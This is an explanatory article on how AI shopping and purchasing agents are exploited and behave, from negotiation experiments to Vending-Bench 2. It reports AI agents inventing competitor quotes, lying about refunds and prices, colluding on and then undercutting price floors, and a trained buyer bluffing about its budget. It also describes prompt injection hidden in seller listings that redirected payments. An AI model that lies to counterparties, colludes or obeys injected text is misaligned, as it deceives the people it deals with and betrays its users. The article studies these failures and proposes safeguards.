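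The value of knowing the other side's limit also depends on who speaks first and how many messages the two sides exchange. Erdogan and colleagues told each side the other's exact limit. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the gain when they made the offer and less than 1% when they replied. With six messages, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to an even split, but Grok 4.7 sellers who spoke first still took almost 99%.

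A merchant can exploit a stated limit without a skilled negotiator, since ordinary software can find the number and repeat it.

### A buyer trained to negotiate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried to make a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, a better buyer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Here the reward for a deal was

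(budget − price)/(budget − seller's cost).

The buying agent earns 1 for getting the item at the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or walking away, and −1 for offering more than its budget. In some training cases, the seller's cost was higher than the budget, so that the agent would learn when to walk away.

The agent first learned to lower its opening offers so much that many sellers walked away. It then raised them a little. As it became more persuasive, it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals.

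One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its entire budget on the next turn. The trained agent opened at $10 and bought the product for $30 after telling the seller, "I can go no higher," even though it had another $26. The reward depends on the price and the budget, so the training does not discourage such bluffs.

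The table shows average rewards against two sellers, the untrained Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.4.

| Buyer | Qwen3-30B selling | GPT-5.4 selling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | −0.27 |

The trained agent earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4, the best of the general-purpose models, against either seller. It kept an advantage even when the researchers told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly everything. However, it closed only 75% of the deals when GPT-5.4 was selling, whereas GPT-5.4 closed 91% as a buyer. The trained agent is therefore better suited to a user who can shop elsewhere than to one who needs the item today.

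### Rehearsing against a copy of the opponent

The trained buyer had practiced against a seller based on the same model it started from. A merchant could do the reverse and practice against a copy of a popular shopping agent. It could run thousands of trial conversations, without losing any real sales, to find the wording that makes the agent raise its offer. The rehearsals would show how the agent tends to behave as it gets close to a user's limit, though they wouldn't reveal any particular user's limit.

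No published experiment seems to have given a seller the buyer's model in this way. The closest is *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), in which a negotiator drafts several messages and, for each one, writes out how the rest of the conversation might go. It has to guess the opponent's replies from what the opponent has said so far. A seller with a copy of the buyer's model could simulate those replies much more realistically.

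The trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.36 with the seller it had trained against and 0.23 with a new seller. So perhaps a third of the lead was specific to the familiar seller, and the rest carried over to the new one. This estimate is rough because the new seller, GPT-5.4, is also tougher and leaves every buyer less to gain.

### How buyers can protect themselves

Zhu and colleagues' buyers showed that telling an agent to keep its budget secret is not enough. Liu tried stronger instructions on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties did not significantly change how often it reached the right outcome without betraying the user. A more elaborate set of rules reduced the betrayals, but also reduced the share of cases in which the agent closed a deal from 59% to 26%.

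An agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know. A user willing to pay $1,000 could tell the agent that the limit is $700, and the agent would then do less harm if it settled early or disclosed the figure. But someone has to decide when to raise the limit, and a seller who notices that refusing raises it will keep refusing. An agent's offers can also reveal its budget, even if it never states the figure. An agent that opens at $50 with $56 to spend has nearly revealed its limit.

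The two sides could also give their private information to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in trades of two kinds of goods. A third model learned what each good was worth to each side and proposed a trade, which each side could privately accept or reject. The total gain came close to the largest possible. When the two agents negotiated directly, they did better knowing only which good the other side preferred than knowing the exact values. Both sides would have to trust whoever ran the mediator, which may be difficult if the shop runs it.

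Fixed price limits prevent a different kind of loss, in which an agent exceeds its budget or accepts an unprofitable contract. Ordinary code outside the language model can enforce these limits and check whether a contract would lose money for the buyer or the seller. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget more often than any other buyer, in about 12% of cases. In the supply-chain study, the weakest model from each AI company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations on average, while the strongest models never did. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, even though only buyers knew the demand. Liang and Xu suggest that this is because a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell, whereas a seller only has to cover its costs.

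A $1,000 spending limit doesn't help a user whose agent pays $999 for something it could have bought for $700. Also comparing the agreed price with the retail price would have stopped the worst overpayments in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A check that Liu added in code blocked nearly all unauthorized agreements but didn't prevent disclosure, because it didn't inspect the agent's messages.

Training helped most in these experiments. It raised the reward, and Qwen3-30B went from offering more than its budget in 10% of negotiations to doing so in 0.1%. But the reward is calculated with the same value for the product however the negotiation goes, so when a seller gives in quickly, training reinforces the agent's tactics. In Akerlof's used-car market, a seller who quickly accepts a low offer is probably selling a lemon, and an agent trained this way could become very good at buying bad cars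 at low prices. To avoid this, the training would need to include goods with hidden defects and base the reward on what each item turned out to be worth.

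## Shopping agents choosing from sellers' listings

In most online shops, the seller sets a fixed price and writes a description, and the buying agent picks one product from a page of listings. The seller knows the product better than the agent does, and can find out what a particular model tends to choose. An agent may choose a poor product because of adverse selection or a lie in the listing. It may also have a bias, such as picking whatever is at the top of the page, which would cost its user money even if every seller were honest.

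Agents also make ordinary mistakes. When Visa tested agents on buying TVs and laptops, they failed nearly half the time, according to Roberts (2026) in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*.

### A shop with randomized listings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to measure what influences a shopping agent's choices. Each page shows eight products of the same kind, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent sees a picture of the page and has to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

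For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few were left. Randomizing the positions and tags let the researchers separate their effects from the appeal of the product itself.

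They then fitted a formula that gives each product a score s based on its price, rating, tags and so on. The agent chooses a product with probability e^s divided by the sum of e^s for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a sale by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If the agent would otherwise choose the product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the tag raises that to 24%.

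The table shows how often each model would choose such a product after a single change. The figures for reviews and price follow from the fitted formula.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
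| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

Position could matter even more. An agent without a position bias would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the second column of the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner only 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker preference for the top row and favored products on the right. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales.

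The response to position is clearly a bias, because a product's place on the page had nothing to do with its quality. The response to tags is harder to judge. The tags were also unrelated to quality in this shop, but a real shop presumably endorses products that sell well, so an agent may be right to give an endorsement some weight. Advertising may still be worth paying for despite the small penalty for "Sponsored", since a seller who pays for an advertisement usually gets a better position too.

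In a simpler test, the eight products differed only in price or only in rating, so one was clearly the best. GPT-4.1 missed a 1% discount in 9% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a rating advantage of 0.1 in 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the higher-rated product. The sellers had no private information in this test. The agents that chose wrongly either didn't notice the difference shown on the page or didn't act on it.

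Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritize price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but some position bias remained. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a picture. A more reliable remedy might be to show the agent the same products in eight arrangements, so that each product occupies each place once, and buy the one it picks most often. This would take eight times as much computing, which is probably worthwhile for expensive purchases but perhaps not for cheap ones.

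Biases can also change suddenly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved between products whose listings hadn't changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster on the study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports that newer models still differ in which positions they favor. The poster features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

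### Rewording the description

A seller usually can't choose its position on the page, but it can rewrite its own listing. Allouah and colleagues picked one product of each kind and gave a second language model the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products. They asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same sequence of shuffled pages.

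The new description raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. It had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the 24 combinations of product and buyer. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone case with Gemini. The seller's model made only one attempt at each description, but a real seller could keep trying until one worked.

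Cruder sales tactics seem to work less well. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight common promotional methods on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents the way they influence people. Scarcity warnings and crossed-out higher prices had mixed or negative effects. This fits the weak response to scarcity tags in the imitation shop.

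The rewritten descriptions were supposed to be truthful, so the sellers gained from their knowledge of the agent, not from deception or secret knowledge of the product. But this kind of bias can still lead to adverse selection. Suppose two phone cases sell for $12 and have the same rating, but one costs $8 to make and the other costs $4 and breaks sooner. If rewording a listing costs $600 and brings 100 extra sales, the maker of the sturdy case would earn an extra $400 before that cost, so only the maker of the flimsy case, who would earn an extra $800, has reason to do it. The agent then buys more flimsy cases because of its bias toward certain words, even though the words are true.

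The opposite can happen with goods that people buy repeatedly. A good toothpaste may bring years of further sales, so its maker can afford to spend more on winning the first sale. The danger is greater for products such as washing machines, which people buy rarely and can't judge until much later.

### Accepting the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace*, by Microsoft's Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), studies a market where the shopping agent has to search for its options, whereas the agent in Allouah and colleagues' shop saw them all at once. Language-model agents act for both the customers and the businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has live music. Its agent searches a directory, asks businesses what they offer, receives proposals and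 pays for one. A purchase that lacks anything the customer asked for is worth nothing, and otherwise a lower price is better.

When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists of results lowered performance further. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose any better.

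Agents strongly favored the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose between contractors. Position in the search results mattered much less, at least for the stronger models.

Accepting the first proposal costs the customer nothing if the others are no better, as seems to have been the case in this test, but it becomes expensive when offers differ. Suppose three contractors each quote a price that is equally likely to be anywhere from $1,000 to $2,000. The first quote averages $1,500 and the lowest of the three averages $1,250, so an agent that always accepts the first quote pays $250 too much on average, even though nobody has deceived it or withheld anything. Once contractors learn that the first quote wins,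 they also have less reason to quote a low price and more reason to spend money on fast replies.

This resembles the race for speed on stock exchanges, and a similar remedy should help. A marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and then deliver them together, in random order. A customer's agent could do the same for itself by refusing to pay until a deadline has passed.

### Which models resisted misleading sellers

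Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading material in their descriptions. Some claimed false credentials or popularity, and others tried to frighten customers away from competitors. The most technical attacks used prompt injection, which means hiding text in a description that the agent may mistake for instructions from its user or operator.

These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though the stronger form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked well on the two small models.

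These results are about deception. Prompt injection goes further than a false claim because it tries to replace the customer's instructions, and a better estimate of the restaurant's quality wouldn't stop an agent from obeying the new ones. Resisting lies and resisting first-offer bias also seem to be separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to mislead, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time.

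### When checking the details is costly

A seller doesn't have to lie about a product's drawbacks if the agent never checks them. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight language models chose between packs of coffee. The models had to request each piece of information separately, so the researchers could see which details the models had checked. In some sessions, each request had a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

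| Instruction | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Find the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't request the pack's weight. Many also skipped the cents, which the test listed separately from the dollars. When the researchers combined dollars and cents in a single field, models still sometimes didn't request the weight.

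The drop in the success rate from 89% to 29% may have been reasonable, because paying $10 to save $2 on a bag of coffee makes no sense, and an agent that accounted for the cost was right to check very little. Comparing the two instructions is more useful. At the same $10 cost, a clear goal raised the success rate from 29% to 83%, which suggests that the agents could find the best price but didn't interpret a vague request as asking for it.

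When inspecting a product takes time or money, informed sellers benefit, whether or not the agent is right to skip the inspection. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $9 and holds 300 grams, and another costs $12 and holds 500 grams. The larger bag is cheaper per 100 grams, at $2.40 instead of $3, but an agent that sees only the price on the label will pick the smaller one. The seller already knows the weight, so it can save money on the feature that agents are least likely to inspect.

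Whether sellers can profit from this depends on how many buyers check. Suppose a seller has 100 potential customers and earns $2 on a full bag of coffee. If it puts in less coffee without changing the price, it earns $3 a bag but loses every customer who checks the weight. If 20 customers check, the seller earns $240 from short bags, compared with $200 from full ones. If 40 check, it earns only $180 from short bags. In this example, the seller keeps the bags full as long as more than a third of its customers check, so customers who don't check also get full bags.

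If few customers check, the result is adverse selection much like in Akerlof's used-car market. Sellers of full bags look expensive next to sellers of short ones, and may have to sell short bags too or leave the market. But unlike a car's hidden faults, which may be impossible to find before the sale, a bag's weight is usually in the listing. A shop can solve most of the problem by displaying the price per 100 grams, and a buying agent can do so by always requesting the weight and calculating that price in ordinary code.

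### Fake deals and fake shops

Newer models still fall for outright fraud. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) reports a test in which nine models did 6,156 rounds of Christmas shopping and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one.

With that many runs, chance can't explain much of the result. If each model did an equal number, Claude Opus avoided the fake in all 684 of its runs, and the other eight models bought it about 42% of the time on average. But thousands of runs can't show how the same models would respond to a different fake, or to one that was harder to spot. The 37% also depends on which models took part, so it isn't an estimate of how often people's shopping agents fall for fraud. An agent that rejected every steep discount would also get a perfect score, so a good test would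 include genuine bargains that look suspicious and measure how often each model rejected them.

Sometimes the whole shop is fake. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned before Black Friday that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to shops that scammers had built with AI. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites included imitations of real retailers, revived websites of defunct ones and shops selling knockoffs. When a risky site appeared in an answer, the chatbots recommended it 57% of the time and warned the shopper away only 9% of the time.

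Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports a higher figure from Podqi, over 18% of answers, but it also includes invalid websites. In Podqi's test, small brands were the most likely to lose customers to fake sites, perhaps because chatbots find less reliable information about them.

Searching many shops can make an agent more likely to fall for a fraud. A fake shop never has to deliver anything, so it can undercut every real one. Suppose 1% of shops are fake and always have the lowest price. A person who compares five shops has about a 5% chance of including a fake. An agent that compares 100 has a 63% chance, and if it buys from the cheapest, it will be cheated whenever a fake is included. As with the winner's curse, the offer that looks best out of many is the one that most needs checking. An agent that searches widely should therefore verify that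 shops are genuine before it compares their prices.

### Many copies of one agent

Human shoppers have biases too, but these differ from person to person. One buys whatever is at the top of the page, another reads every review, and a third always buys the brand their parents bought. Copies of a language model may choose somewhat differently from one purchase to the next, but they share the same tendencies, so a seller who discovers what works on one copy can use it on all of them.

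Finding a weakness in a model costs a seller about the same however many buyers use that model, so a widely used model is a more profitable target. Suppose shopping agents buy 10,000 desk lamps a month, and a seller earns $5 on each lamp it sells. For $2,000, the seller can find a description that raises its market share by five percentage points among buyers using one particular model. If every buyer uses that model, the seller gains 500 sales and $2,500 a month, and recovers the $2,000 within the first month. If buyers are evenly divided among five models with different preferences, the description brings only 100 extra sales and $500 a month. The seller then needs four months to recover the $2,000, and an update to the model may remove the advantage before then.

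Shared habits also weaken the protection that careful buyers give to careless ones. In the coffee example, the seller keeps its bags full if more than a third of its customers check the weight. A mixed group of customers may well include that many. But if all 100 use copies of an agent that never asks for the weight, the seller loses no customers by selling short bags and earns $300 instead of the $200 it would earn from full ones. Shared habits can help buyers too, because short bags stop selling as soon as the developer updates the agent to always check the weight.

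Different models may also make similar choices. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports that in tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, a product chosen by one shopping agent was also chosen by at least one other 73% of the time. This agreement isn't in itself evidence of bias, since good agents should often agree on the best product. More specific requests changed some of the choices. Allouah and colleagues, however, found clear differences. When shopping for a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

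Competition between sellers would limit the profit from exploiting shared biases. If all eight sellers on a page tailor their descriptions to the same model, they can't all gain market share, but they would still have to pay for the testing, much as high-speed traders have to keep paying for faster connections. Competition limits fraudsters less, because they can make money from a trick that works on a popular agent for only a few days. It is therefore especially important for the developer to hear about fraud quickly and correct every copy of the agent at once.

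## Purchasing agents and dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2

The shopping agents in these experiments mostly made only one purchase, but a purchasing agent for a business has to keep buying, sometimes from suppliers who overcharge it or take its money and deliver nothing. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model does this while running a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, some of them real.

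### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than 10 days in a row. It searches the internet for wholesalers, agrees on prices by email and pays for its orders, which arrive at a storage room. It then stocks the machine and sets the retail prices. Sales depend on these prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

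Some suppliers are honest and others are adversarial, and the agent has to work out for itself which are which. The honest ones still try to get as much as they can from each customer. The adversarial ones may quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, attracting a buyer with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Deliveries can be late, and even a trusted supplier can go out of business.

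Bait-and-switch is closer to fraud than to adverse selection. An agent that always orders from the cheapest wholesaler is especially likely to fall for it, just as a shopping agent that looks for the lowest price may end up at a fake store.

A supplier's finances are a clearer case of private information. A wholesaler that is about to close has a strong reason to want payment in advance. Suppose 10 wholesalers out of 100 are about to fail, and all 10 offer a 20% discount for prepayment, while only 10 of the 90 sound ones do. Half of the wholesalers offering the discount are then about to fail, compared with a tenth of all wholesalers. An agent that accepts the offer on $300 of goods pays $240, has an even chance of receiving nothing, and loses $90 on average.

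### What an inflated price does to the profit on soda

Vending machines have thin margins. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a round of the competitive version in which the agents bought drinks for $1.50 and sold them for about $2.15, a profit of about 65 cents each. At a wholesale price of $1.90, the profit would fall to about 25 cents, and at $2.40 the agent would lose about 25 cents on every drink.

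The agent can raise its retail price, but it will then sell less. Suppose the machine sells 60 − 20p cans a day at a price of p dollars, which is 20 cans at $2 and none at $3. If each can costs the agent c dollars, its daily profit is

(p − c) × (60 − 20p).

This is highest when p is halfway between c and $3, and the profit is then 5 × (3 − c)².

| Wholesale price | Best retail price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit before the $2 fee |
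|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 20 | $20.00 |
| $1.50 | $2.25 | 15 | $11.25 |
| $2.00 | $2.50 | 10 | $5.00 |
| $2.40 | $2.70 | 6 | $1.80 |

Doubling the wholesale price from $1 to $2 cuts the profit by three-quarters, even though the agent adjusts its own price perfectly. At $2.40, the soda no longer earns enough to pay for the machine.

### Which models found good suppliers

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can for soda and $6 for energy drinks. Andon Labs thought it trusted its suppliers too much. In one run, it paid a supplier before settling the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

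Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an early leader, tended to look for suppliers with good prices from the start instead of bargaining with expensive ones. This makes sense when some suppliers quote absurd prices. An agent that talks a supplier down from $2.40 to $1.80 gets a 25% discount but still pays more than one that finds a supplier charging $1.50. Gemini ended the year with just under $5,500 on average, according to Futurism, and the best model now makes nearly three times as much.

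The table shows the average final balances of selected models, each running its machine alone, as of late September 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, at two levels of reasoning effort, come from Anthropic. The rest come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Honesty towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
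| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | $5,787 | No lies found |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | $2,992 | No lies found |

Each balance is an average of only five or six runs, and the results vary a lot. The leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5, so the order of the models in third to fifth place is not reliable.

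Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites this figure as evidence that even the top models fall far short of skilled people. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that amount. But the estimate is a calculation, not a human player's score. It assumes that the player sells family-size bags of Doritos, the most profitable item the first models found, and gets suppliers to halve their prices. It also assumes that the player spends about 60 days learning what sells, then earns about $206 a day for the rest of the year. A player who failed to get the half-price deals would make much less.

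### Claude Opus 4.8 and the scam suppliers

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also negotiated poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7's.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, though. Opus 4.7 and other recent Claude models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found no similar misconduct in Opus 4.8 except some price-fixing with competitors, which was less frequent than before.

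According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, some of Opus 4.7's training had focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misbehavior, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. It says that, as a result, the new model did not misbehave in Vending-Bench as Opus 4.7 had, but was easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. Anthropic added that it was working on training to improve business skills without the misconduct.

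This doesn't show that a model has to become dishonest to resist scams. Anthropic removed training in business skills and training against adversaries together, and doesn't say which of them encouraged the dishonesty. Rewarding a model for profit could teach it to lie, since a successful lie earns the same reward as a successful honest argument, whereas practice at recognizing swindlers need not have that effect. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained to haggle learned to say it couldn't pay more when it could, and nothing in its reward discouraged that.

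The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole drop in earnings either. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 made $7,945 less than Opus 4.7, but at high effort it made only $2,184 less. Andon Labs suspects that thinking too long hurt the model's performance. At maximum effort, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its working memory filled up and it had to summarize and discard earlier material more than twice as often. An agent that loses its notes on which suppliers cheated it may well pay them again. The gap at high effort is therefore a better guide to how much the missing training reduced earnings, though the two models differ in other ways too.

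Suppliers weren't responsible for all the lost money. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. The thirtyfold increase in payments to scammers is hard to interpret without knowing how little Opus 4.7 paid them. If the $9,000 membership came from one of five solo runs, it lowered the average by about $1,800, which is less than a quarter of the gap at maximum effort. The total cost would be somewhat higher, because money lost early in the year can't buy stock.

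Opus 4.8 behaved better, but when it turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to be worried about punishment within the simulation. In one case it decided that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had instead written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only because it expects to be caught may behave differently when it thinks it won't be.

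### Models that lied to get better prices

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, went back to deceiving suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it tried to get a lower price from one supplier by falsely claiming that a competing distributor had quoted less. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler to control that competitor's prices. Despite these tactics, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort when it ran a machine alone.

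Opus 5 followed in July and earned $11,182, a record at the time, though it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the variation between runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids during the test. The article attributes the record to the competitive version of the benchmark, but the figure comes from solo runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model yet on an automated audit of its behavior, so a good result on a broad audit evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest with suppliers.

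Andon Labs gives more detail about Opus 5.5, which it tested in September. In one run, the model was paying $1.35 for soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a discount. It then told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it cut about a fifth off the prices it had actually agreed to and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted several months.

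Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This strict test makes the examples convincing, but it could miss some lies.

Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can after inventing the $1.00 quote. The new supplier might have agreed to $1.00 without the lie if Opus 5.5 had simply asked for it or offered a larger order.

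### The competitive version

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Because they compete for the same customers, their balances aren't comparable with solo results. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone but $10,530 in the September Arena games, where Opus 5.5 made $8,094 and Grok 4.7 made $7,930.

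The other agents can be as dangerous as the suppliers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol faced Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Andon Labs says that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so cutting a price by one cent can greatly increase profit. Suppose three machines split 30 customers a day equally, selling drinks that cost $1.50 for $2.15. Each machine makes a daily profit of $6.50. If one charges $2.14 and takes all 30 customers, it makes $19.20 a day and the others make nothing until they react. By agreeing to the price floor, the other agents told their competitor exactly what price it had to beat. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about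 $3,200.

Lying to suppliers did not guarantee success in the Arena either. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 there in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the claim that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. In June, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the more honest Opus 4.8.

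### Real customers and an AI shopkeeper

An agent's customers can also exploit it. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. On an item that cost the shop $8 and was listed at $10, that discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

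A similar AI shopkeeper in a newsroom started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

The customers only had to discover that the shopkeeper gave in to persistent requests. They didn't need to know more than it did about snacks or tungsten, and anyone who found an argument that worked could share it with colleagues. These were older models, and the customers were partly playing a game, so the losses are weak evidence of how often today's agents would give in. But real people came up with requests that the designers of a simulation might not have thought to include.

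### Whether resisting exploitation requires dishonesty

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that lying doesn't increase earnings. It made more money than any other model in the table without telling a lie that Andon Labs could find. Fable 5 lied and still did poorly, and Opus 5.5 lied but earned over $6,000 less than GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons can't settle whether lying helps, because the models differ in many other ways, and Astra might have made even more if it had lied.

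An agent can protect itself from dishonest suppliers without making false statements. It can compare quotes, place a small trial order, refuse to pay before it knows the full terms, and walk away. It can also bargain hard by asking for a low price or citing a competitor's real offer. Opus 5.5 sent invented quotes to new suppliers, who had probably had little chance to cheat it, so the quotes look more like an attempt to gain an advantage than a defense against fraud.

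Testers would need to measure wariness and deceit separately. The share of its money that an agent sends to dishonest suppliers shows how easily they fool it. The test should also count the good offers it rejects, as with fake deals. Testers could measure deceit as the share of the agent's factual claims that it knew to be false. If an agent lies just as often when every supplier is honest, its lies are not a response to danger.

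Testers could also use ordinary code to block lies about other suppliers' prices. The code would compare any price an agent attributes to another supplier with the quotes in its inbox, and block the email if they don't match. The fall in profits would show how much the lies had earned, and so how much a firm would give up by using an honest agent.

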